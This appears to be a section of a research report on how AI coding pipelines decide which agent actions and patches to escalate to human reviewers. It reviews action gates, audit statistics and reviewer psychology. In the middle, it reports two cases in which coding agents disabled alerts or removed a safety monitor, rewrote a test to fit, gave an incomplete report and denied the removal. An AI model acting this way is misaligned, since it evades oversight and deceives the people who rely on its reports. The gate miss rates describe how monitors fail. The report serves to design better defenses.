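RADAR also uses a trigger based on past results rather than confidence or disagreement. Each runbook, a stored set of instructions for one kind of automated change, must have caused no incidents and had few reverts and few rejections by engineers over the past 60 days, across a minimum number of merged changes. If two runbooks produce identical code, RADAR will still block the one with a history of reverts.

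### Gates on single actions

Coding tools face the same choice many times within one task, because an agent may try to delete files or send data long before it submits a patch. Three tools now pass such actions to a second model. Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues (2026) describe OpenAI's version in *Auto-review of agent actions without synchronous human oversight*, and Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes a similar one. Gomes and McPeak describe the version in the code editor Cursor in *Governing agent autonomy with Auto-review*.

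| Tool | Actions the second model checks | Actions blocked | When a person gets involved |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's Codex | Those outside its sandbox, 720 of 10,000 in an illustrative sample | 7 of the 720 | When the agent finds no safer route, 3 of 10,000 |
| Claude Code | Shell commands, web requests and edits outside the project, among others | 0.4% of 10,000 real actions, as false alarms | After 3 blocks in a row or 20 in a session |
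| Cursor | Those that no allowlist or sandbox covers | About 4% | At least once in about 7% of chats |

The signal here is a judgement about harm and permission and has little to do with whether the code is correct. Each tool also lets the agent look for a safer route before it involves a person.

In Claude Code's gate, a fast first check blocked 8.5% of harmless actions and missed 6.6% of dangerous actions that went beyond what the user had authorized. A second, slower check of everything the first one flagged cut false alarms to 0.4% but raised misses to 17%. If one action in 1,000 is dangerous, the second check prevents about 810 false alarms in every 10,000 actions and lets through about one more dangerous action. The second check is worthwhile unless a dangerous action does more than about 800 times as much harm as a false alarm.

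The 17% comes from 52 real cases, so the true rate could be from about 9% to 30%. Anthropic collected those cases from sessions where an employee refused the action or somebody flagged it later, so they don't include dangerous actions that nobody noticed. Trębacz and colleagues tested Codex's gate on synthetic cases, and it missed about 10% of overeager actions.

Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports serious harm that the user hadn't asked for in 2.4% of sessions with the gate and 6.3% of sessions with manual approval. Both figures cover only sessions that a safety system had already flagged. Users also choose their mode, so the two groups may have been doing different work.

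People's approvals aren't much better as labels. According to the same post, users approved 97% of permission prompts but rejected 39% of plans. Labeling every approved command as correct would leave almost no failures to learn from.

### Two agents that weakened their own monitoring

In October 2026, OpenAI disclosed two cases in which coding agents interfered with the systems that monitor them. Help Net Security's *OpenAI’s coding agents talked themselves out of being monitored* (2026) gives the fullest account.

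In the first, a researcher asked an agent running GPT-6.1 Sol to build evaluation tasks from employee feedback in Slack, a workplace chat app. The agent was not allowed to post there while searching. When the monitor on its work stalled, the agent decided that this rule didn't cover automatic safety alerts, and a subagent (an agent it had started) agreed. The agent then reversed its decision. The subagent emptied the lists of people who receive alerts and allowed results to be saved only if alerts were suppressed. The monitor kept recording, but nobody received an alert. The agent told the researcher only that it had sent no messages.

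In the second, a user asked an agent running GPT-6 Astra to copy part of a program from a reference change. Another agent had already told it never to disable the monitor. When it passed the job to a subagent, it weakened this instruction to monitoring "as appropriate" to the reference code, and it and the subagent both took that as permission to remove the monitor. They also replaced a test that required monitoring with one that required monitoring to be absent. The agent reported the work as finished and, when the user asked, denied that it had removed the monitor.

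The Straits Times' *OpenAI says its AI agents weakened internal monitoring system* dates the cases to October 3 and 6. CNA's *OpenAI says its AI agents disabled their own safety monitors* reports that OpenAI had also seen several agents launch software with monitoring switched off. OpenAI does not yet have a satisfying explanation. It raised harmless persistence at a task as one possibility, according to The Pulse of NH's *OpenAI says its AI agents disabled their own monitoring* (2026), and is testing whether its models tend to evade monitoring. A rate can't be calculated from these two cases without a count of comparable tasks.

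The two cases show why a pipeline should not depend only on what an agent reports. The first agent's report was true but left out the important part, and the second agent's answer was false. A self-reported confidence of 95% would not have protected against either problem. The tests would not have helped in the second case either, because the agents had rewritten the relevant one to fit their change.

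A pipeline can instead decide what to escalate from the change itself. For example, a rule could escalate any change to monitoring code, alert lists or existing tests, however confident the agent is. Claude Code's gate partly does this, because it receives the user's messages and the agent's actions but not the agent's explanations. Anthropic removed the explanations so that an agent couldn't persuade the gate to make a bad decision.

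The rule and its records also need to be out of the agent's reach. OpenAI already required Auto-review for internal Codex use and expected it to block attempts to bypass security measures, yet nothing stopped either run automatically. OpenAI has since given the reviewer specific instructions about monitoring. It also plans to require a written safety case for each kind of workload and to shut down any workload without an adequate one.

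### Auditing what the pipeline accepted

Almost all these records miss errors in accepted proposals unless the errors cause visible trouble, because engineers examine the proposals that a pipeline escalates but seldom look at the ones it accepts. Meta, for example, tracks reverts and incidents, which are both visible trouble. Adams and colleagues leave the rate of escaped defects to future work.

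A random audit can estimate that rate. In the running example, the pipeline accepts 700 proposals a week. Suppose engineers check 100 of them, drawn at random, and find 10 faults. The best estimate of the fault rate is 10%, but chance affects which proposals they draw. The usual 95% interval takes in every fault rate that is reasonably compatible with the result:

- At a true rate of about 5%, a sample of 100 would contain 10 or more faults only 2.5% of the time.
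- At a true rate of about 18%, it would contain 10 or fewer only 2.5% of the time.

The true rate is therefore probably between 5% and 18%, or 35 to 125 faults among the 700 accepted proposals. Without the audit, the team would know only about the 120 faults that reviewers found in the escalated proposals. Together, these counts imply that the signal caught roughly half to three-quarters of all faults.

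At half an hour per proposal, the audit takes 50 hours, and it still doesn't show whether the team should review more. With these costs, reviewing the accepted group is worthwhile if more than 10% of it is faulty, and the interval extends well above and below 10%. Auditing four times as many proposals would roughly halve the width of the interval, to between 7% and 13% if the share of faults stayed the same. The team can spread the audits over several weeks as long as the pipeline doesn't change.

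The precision of a fault rate estimated from random audits depends much more on the number of changes audited than on the number merged. A hundred audits would give nearly the same confidence interval for RADAR's 331,720 merged changes as for 5,000. Even if those 100 audits found no faults, the true fault rate could still be nearly 4%.

Auditors miss some faults. If they catch 70% of them, finding 10 faults in 100 audited proposals suggests a true fault rate of about 14%, with a range of 7% to 25%. A team can estimate the catch rate by including some proposals with known faults in the audit.

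A team can audit risky areas more heavily if it weights the results by group size. Suppose 100 of the 700 accepted proposals touch payments and 600 don't. The team audits 50 from each group and finds 5 faults in the payment changes and 1 in the others. Pooling the two samples gives a fault rate of 6%. The weighted estimate is 100 × 10% + 600 × 2% = 22 faults, or about 3% of the 700 proposals.

The pipeline should draw the audit sample after it has decided which proposals to accept, and the agent should not be able to learn which ones were sampled. Otherwise the agent could take more care with audited work, and the audit would understate the faults in the rest.

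### Recalibrating when the model changes

An audit's results apply to the pipeline that produced the proposals. A new model may make different mistakes or use the confidence scale differently, so if 5% of the proposals that passed a threshold last month were faulty, 10% may be faulty after an upgrade. The acceptance rate may stay the same, so a dashboard that shows only volumes would not reveal the increase in faults.

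In the companies' records, performance changed with both the code under review and the models used. According to ZenML, Atlassian's resolution rate fell from about 40% to 33% when it extended its filter to all its repositories, and retraining restored the rate. At Uber, replacing only the model that scored the comments, OpenAI's o4-mini-high, with GPT-4.1 lowered a combined measure of precision and recall by 4.5 points. Uber periodically tests newer models on code changes with known faults and uses the pair of models that scores best.

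The labels may need updating too. When Cursor changed its policy on which actions to block, its engineers relabelled their test cases, because the old labels followed the old policy. They also ran each case several times. If the gate allowed an action in six runs and blocked it in four, they usually found that the policy was unclear and tightened the wording.

A track record should also be tied to a model version. RADAR keeps a 60-day history for each runbook, so if the model behind a runbook changes on day 50, most of the runbook's clean record comes from the old model. A pipeline can avoid this by storing the model version with every proposal and starting a new record when the version changes. It should do the same for the model that reviews proposals or gives the second opinion.

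If a new model raises the fault rate among accepted proposals from 5% to 10%, a team needs roughly 200 audits of the new model's accepted proposals to have an 80% chance of noticing, which takes about 100 hours in the running example. Until then, the team can keep the old model for automatic merging and run the new one in observe-only mode, or accept fewer of the new model's proposals. Google was similarly cautious when it introduced AutoCommenter, which comments on breaches of coding guidelines. DX's *Using AI to encourage best practices in the code review process* reports that Google's team began with a confidence threshold of 0.98 and tried the tool on themselves for a month, then on 3,000 volunteers, before giving it to half of all developers and finally to everyone.

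## Studies of the people who receive the flags

Most of the calculations so far assume that reviewers catch every fault in the proposals they see. At the 70% catch rate considered earlier, reviewers find 84 of the 120 flagged faults in the running example, and 116 of the week's 200 faults escape. The catch rate may be even lower for escalated proposals, because models tend to be unsure about vague requests and complicated code, which are hard for people too. Jung and colleagues found that human judges agreed with each other less often on the items that a chain of models had passed to people.

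### How many faults programmers catch

In *Looks Fine to Me*, Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues (2026) had 36 programmers build six small Python features with a coding agent. In two tasks the agent wrote correct code, in two its code failed the project's checks, and in two it introduced a defect that the checks did not detect. The instructions warned that the checks covered only basic functionality. Participants could read and edit the code, run it on their own inputs and question the agent.

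They fixed 28 of 71 silent defects, or 39%. Beginners fixed 17% and advanced programmers 57%, and the rate for single tasks ranged from 8% to 75%. When participants missed a defect, they still rated their confidence in the code at 4 or 5 out of 5 in 79% of cases. The researchers also recorded how far each attempt got:

| Stage | Attempts that reached it, of 71 |
|---|---|
| Made any check beyond the required one | 65 |
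| Checked a risk specific to the task | 40 |
| Produced evidence that could reveal the defect | 35 |
| Recognized the defect | 30 |
| Fixed it | 26 |

Participants fixed two more defects in other ways. Most participants checked the code, but they often used the wrong check. In one task, the agent's code for totalling a member's charges ignored refunds. Rerunning the supplied example might not reveal this, but entering a charge and an equal refund would, because the balance should then be zero.

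With a catch rate of 39%, reviewing the 300 flagged proposals in the running example would bring the total to about 913 hours, not far below the 1,000 hours with no review. Reviewing everything would bring it to about 1,105 hours. However, nobody had warned the participants about these particular tasks, so 39% is a better guide to reviews of unflagged work than of flagged work. The tasks were also short, and the researchers had planted the defects.

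An assertion is a line of code that raises an error if a condition is false. In *Programmers Are Poor and Overconfident Judges of LLM-Generated Assertions*, Kaufman and Murali (2026) asked 86 Python programmers, two-thirds of them professionals, to judge whether assertions written by GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 correctly described what a function should return. The programmers accepted 74% of the correct assertions but rejected only 49% of the incorrect ones, with about the same confidence in both cases. Experience made no measurable difference.

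If reviewers judged patches equally well, they would catch about 59 of the 120 flagged faults and reject about 47 of the 180 correct proposals in the queue. The cost calculations leave out these wrong rejections, which send good work back to be redone.

### Automation bias

Automation bias is the tendency to accept a machine's suggestion too readily. In *Deep Learning-based Code Reviews* (2024), 29 developers carried out 72 reviews of programs with planted problems, and in some cases they started from a review written by ChatGPT. In those cases, they kept on average 89% of the issues ChatGPT had listed and commented mostly on the places it had pointed to. When they started without one, they commented on more varied places. ChatGPT's review increased the number of minor problems developers found, but not the number of serious ones.

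A flag on one line could narrow a reviewer's attention in the same way. If an agent changes the login limit on the website but not in the mobile version, a highlight on the website code draws the reviewer away from the missing change.

Labelling code as AI-written doesn't seem to make people read it more closely. *Same Scrutiny, More Time* (Khojah, Gomes de Oliveira Neto and colleagues, 2026) tracked the eyes of 32 practitioners as they reviewed Python code. People had written all of it, but some passages were falsely labelled as written by a language model. The label increased reading time by up to 60% for more complex passages. Participants' eyes jumped the same distance between resting points with or without the label, which suggests that they read no more thoroughly, although many said they had. The study did not measure how many faults participants found, so the extra time may still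 have helped.

*How Researchers Use and Verify AI Coding Assistants* (2026) cites an experiment from another field in which people relied less on wrong advice when they had to engage with the task before seeing the AI's answer, though this took more effort. A pipeline could hide the models' verdicts until the reviewer has recorded their own. It could also mix proposals selected for audit into the ordinary queue without marking them, because an auditor who knows the pipeline has already accepted a change may look less hard for faults.

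### Alarm fatigue

Alarm fatigue sets in when people get so many false alarms that they start to ignore the real ones. In the running example, 180 of the 300 flagged proposals are correct, so three alarms in five are false.

Reviewer fatigue could cancel the benefit of a more sensitive trigger. With Jain and colleagues' panel of 14 judges, escalating whenever any judge objected would send reviewers about 145 faults, compared with 107 when only Gemini 2.5 Pro's objections counted, but it would also make the queue up to twice as long. If reviewers catch 70% of the faults in the shorter queue, they would need to catch at least 52% of those in the longer one to find more faults overall.

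No controlled study in this report measures how quickly reviewers' catch rates fall as false alarms accumulate. *Who Pays the Review Cost?* (October 2026) calls for controlled and field studies of fatigue and automation bias among people who review AI-written changes.

The older evidence is indirect. *Why Security Defects Go Unnoticed during Code Reviews?* (2021) compared 516 reviews in the Chromium OS project that caught a security defect with 374 that missed one. Reviewers who had done more reviews were less likely to catch the defect, and the paper recommends balancing the load to avoid fatigue. But a reviewer's total number of reviews doesn't measure their workload on a given day, and people who review a lot may also get harder changes. Attention can also vary within a single review. In *First Come First Served* (2022), an experiment with 106 participants, a file's position in the change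 affected whether people found one of two planted defects.

### Missing faults because they are rare

People also miss a larger share of targets when targets are rare, which psychologists call the prevalence effect. Comparable measurements for code review are lacking, so the figures here come from medical images. *Managing Cognitive Bias in Human Labeling Operations for Rare-Event AI* (Epping, Caplin and colleagues, 2026) reanalysed an experiment in which students sorted images of white blood cells into cancerous and non-cancerous. When 10% of the cells were cancerous, students missed 51% of them on average. When cancerous cells were more common, students missed a smaller share of them but raised more false alarms.

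If code reviewers behave in the same way, escalation may also make them better at spotting faults, because they meet faults more often. In the running example, 40% of proposals in the flagged queue are faulty, compared with 20% of all proposals. Only 11% of accepted proposals are faulty, so reviewers who audit those may miss a larger share of the faults. A team that measures its reviewers' catch rate on the flagged queue may therefore overestimate the share of faults its auditors find.

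Adding reviewers doesn't help if the majority decides and each reviewer misses more than half the faults. If each of three reviewers catches a fault with probability p, independently of the others, then

chance that a majority catches it = p³ + 3p²(1 − p)

When each reviewer has a less than 50% chance of catching a fault, a majority vote of independent reviewers is less likely to catch it than a single reviewer. In the 10% condition, Epping and colleagues found that larger groups missed more cancerous cells. A rule that stops a change when any reviewer objects would catch more faults. Three independent reviewers who each catch 49% of faults would together catch 87%, though reviewers who all expect few faults will tend to miss the same ones. The rule would also stop more good changes.

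Feedback on known cases may reduce the effect. Epping and colleagues ran a field experiment on a platform where people label medical images, and showed them the right answer after some of the images. Of the images without feedback, 20% were cancerous. People missed fewer of these cancerous images when half of the feedback images were cancerous than when 20% were. A software team could add old proposals with known faults to the ones under review and tell reviewers afterwards whether they found the faults.

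Two results from Dissanayake and colleagues' experiment hint that the same may apply to code. First, after participants saw how their first three solutions had done, the share of silent defects they fixed rose from 28% to 51% in the other three. They made extra checks about as often as before, but more of those checks were relevant. Practice could explain some of the gain. Second, participants fixed 12 of 24 silent defects that came right after a visible failure, but only 1 of 11 when one correct task came in between. Only six people produced those 11 attempts, so Dissanayake and colleagues treat this result as suggestive.

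### Highlighting doubtful code

A tool can highlight the parts of a proposal that are most likely to be wrong, instead of flagging the whole proposal. *Generation Probabilities Are Not Enough* (Vasconcelos, Bansal and colleagues, 2023) compared two ways of choosing those parts. The experiment used OpenAI's Codex, a model from 2022, so its value now is mainly historical.

Thirty programmers each corrected three faulty Python programs, with ten minutes per program. One program had no highlights, one had highlights on tokens that Codex had given a probability below about 69%, and one had highlights on tokens that people were likely to edit. To identify these likely edits, the researchers had earlier asked other programmers to correct the same programs and highlighted every token that at least four out of six had changed.

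| | No highlights | Low-probability tokens | Tokens likely to be edited |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average time | 9.3 minutes | 9.6 minutes | 8.6 minutes |
| Unit tests passed | 38% | 30% | 50% |
| Highlighted tokens that people changed | – | 26% | 65% |
| Same tokens changed when not highlighted | – | 23% | 47% |

Highlights based on token probability had almost no effect on what people changed. They often fell on correct code, such as a function's name or the start of a loop, and one participant ignored them all because there were so many that they became "noise". Highlights based on likely edits saved time compared with the probability highlights, but the differences in tests passed could be due to chance.

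The edit highlights were also a best case, because they came from people who had already corrected the same three programs. A pipeline has no such record for a new patch. Vasconcelos and colleagues suggest training a general model on logs of developers' edits instead. Even good highlights may encourage people to stop too early. In one program, removing the single highlighted character made the code pass the tests but left an edge-case bug. Three of the nine people who saw that highlight submitted the incomplete fix, about the same share as in the other groups, but they submitted it sooner.

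No one seems to have published a replication with newer models. In September 2026, *How Researchers Use and Verify AI Coding Assistants* still cited a single study for the finding that probability highlights don't change behaviour. Token probabilities could still help in choosing which proposals to escalate, because a low probability can be a useful sign that a patch contains a fault even when it is a poor guide to where the fault is.

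### What developers prefer and report

Koohestani and colleagues, who analysed JetBrains' completion logs, also studied how developers want confidence displayed. They held design sessions with three interface designers, interviewed five developers and surveyed 153 more. They conclude that developers clearly prefer colour cues to numbers.

The preference for colour over numbers comes from the five interviews, in which developers said that a score alone gave them too little to act on. The survey didn't test this preference, because both of its designs used colour. Of the respondents, 51% chose the design that marked doubtful lines in yellow in a panel of generated code, 37% chose the one that put a yellow signal next to an autocompletion, and about 11% rejected both. Respondents gave both designs a median of 3 out of 5 for usefulness. They saw only still pictures, and the study did not measure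 whether either design helped anyone find faults.

All five interviewees also wanted to set the threshold themselves. That may suit a coding assistant, but in a review pipeline it would let each engineer decide how many faults get through.

In several studies, what people reported did not match what happened. In Kaufman and Murali's experiment, participants who read vague explanations were more confident but no more accurate. In *First Come First Served*, developers misjudged whether a defect's position had affected their chance of finding it. *Feeling Easier, Working Harder* (2026) found that AI help made understanding Java code feel easier but increased the workload, because people had to manage and check the assistant as well as read the code.

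*How far can AI coding agents go independently?*, a TechRadar opinion piece by an executive at the software company Gearset, cites 2026 research by Sonar, which sells code-checking tools. According to the article, 38% of developers said that AI-written code takes more effort to review than code by human colleagues, and developers estimated that AI writes or significantly assists 42% of code. The article doesn't give the number of respondents or the wording of the question.

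Most of the 239 practitioners surveyed in *Plausible Is Not Enough* (2026) reported lower initial trust in AI-written pull requests than in human-written ones, but they described much the same range of checks for both. *The Impact of AI Coding Assistants on Software Engineering* (2026) surveyed developers at two points in time and found that their work had shifted away from creating code and towards verifying it, although code review itself had not increased.

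None of these surveys can show how many faults reviewers catch, or whether extra effort is a problem. In Dissanayake and colleagues' experiment, people spent an average of 10.8 minutes on tasks where they dealt with the silent defect and 5.8 minutes on those where they missed it. Some of the extra time presumably went into fixing the defect, but a reviewer who reports more effort may be doing a better job. *Who Pays the Review Cost?* also acknowledges that the term "low-effort" in its questions about AI contributions may have influenced respondents.

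### What a flag should contain

If the pipeline escalates the login patch with the faulty "<=", it could show the engineer a score of 62%, the reasons two models disagree about the patch, or an input on which two versions of the patch behave differently.

Showing reviewers a confidence score has the weakest support. When Vasconcelos and colleagues showed participants a design with one score for a whole program, most disliked it, and one saw little difference between 80% and 90%. These are preferences, and none of the experiments here tested whether a score changes how many faults reviewers find. The pipeline can still use the score to order the queue without displaying it. Hiding the score also avoids the risk that reviewers treat "88% confident" as a reason to approve.

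Explanations help only if they are specific. Kaufman and Murali attached explanations to some of the assertions and found no overall benefit, even when the explanations were accurate. Explanations that left out part of what the assertion required were harmful. With these, participants' accuracy was 54%, significantly lower than with exact explanations and lower than the 63% with no explanation. Their confidence nevertheless rose from 3.99 to 4.25 out of 5. *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (2026) summarizes earlier research showing that explanations help only as far as they let people verify the answer, and that people check more when checking takes less effort.

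Two conflicting explanations may work better than one, because the engineer can see that something needs settling. Koohestani and colleagues cite research in which a single explanation made people rely more on both right and wrong answers, while inconsistencies served as a warning. That research concerned language models in general, so the effect on code reviewers is uncertain.

Naming the suspected kind of fault has stronger support from code review. In *Less is More* (2022), telling developers to look for security problems multiplied their odds of finding a vulnerability by eight. If 20% would have found it without the instruction, 67% would find it with the instruction. *Software Security during Modern Code Review* (2022) describes an earlier experiment in which many developers missed a well-known vulnerability, but a good share of others found it once they knew the change contained one.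 The warnings were true in both cases, and reviewers may come to take such warnings less seriously in a queue where three alarms in five are false.

The best evidence favours an input that separates the candidate programs. Fakhoury, Naik and colleagues (2024), in *LLM-based Test-driven Interactive Code Generation*, describe a system called TiCoder that writes several programs and tests for a task, and then asks the user whether a test's expected output is right. It prefers tests that divide the programs evenly:

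split score = programs in the smaller group ÷ programs in the larger group

One group passes the test and the other fails it. Programs that crash don't count. In the login example with ten programs, a test with three failed attempts separates the six "<" programs from the three "<=" programs and scores 0.5. Tests with zero, two or four failed attempts score 0 because all nine programs give the same result.

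In a study of this approach, 15 programmers tried to pick the one correct program out of five. GPT-3.5 had written the four faulty programs, and the correct one came from the MBPP benchmark. Each programmer did three tasks, using a different method for each.

| Method | Correct choices | Mental workload, out of 100 |
|---|---|---|
| See all five programs | 40% | 45 |
| First judge whether two tests are right | 84% | 28 |
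| First supply the expected outputs of two tests | 64% | 30 |

After the tests, the system removed programs that contradicted the user's answers. Both methods significantly reduced the workload that programmers reported, but only the first significantly increased the share of correct choices. The differences in time could be due to chance. Guessing can't account for most of the gain in correct choices, even though it is easier with fewer programs left, because users who answered correctly still had three or four to choose from.

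Some people also answered the questions incorrectly. One task was to find the smallest number missing from a list, starting from 0. Everyone who saw the list 1, 2, 4, 6 with the proposed answer 0 correctly accepted it, but half of those who had to supply the answer themselves wrote 3. A wrong answer makes the system discard the correct program. A flag could therefore show both outputs and ask which is right, with an option for "unclear". Fakhoury and colleagues also recommend letting users skip a question.

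Dissanayake and colleagues' figures help explain why such inputs may work. Only 35 of the 71 attempts produced evidence that could reveal the defect, but the programmer recognized the defect in 30 of those 35. Most of the difficulty was in finding a revealing input, which a pipeline can automate. Reviewers who are given an input may understand it less well than programmers who thought of it themselves, so 30 out of 35 is probably optimistic for reviewers.

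An engineer also needs to know what the change was for. In Khojah and colleagues' experiment, 14 of the 32 participants used the prompt shown with the labelled code, some to check whether the code did what the prompt asked and others to understand the code. Including the original request in a flag would help with both.

A distinguishing input can't help with a fault that every version shares, and a pipeline can't produce such an input for plans. A flag could instead point to the first step after which the plans leave the system in different states. There is little evidence on plans. *Plan-Then-Execute* (2025), a study of language-model agents as everyday assistants, found that involving users in planning helped to repair imperfect plans but did not make their trust in the agent better match its performance.
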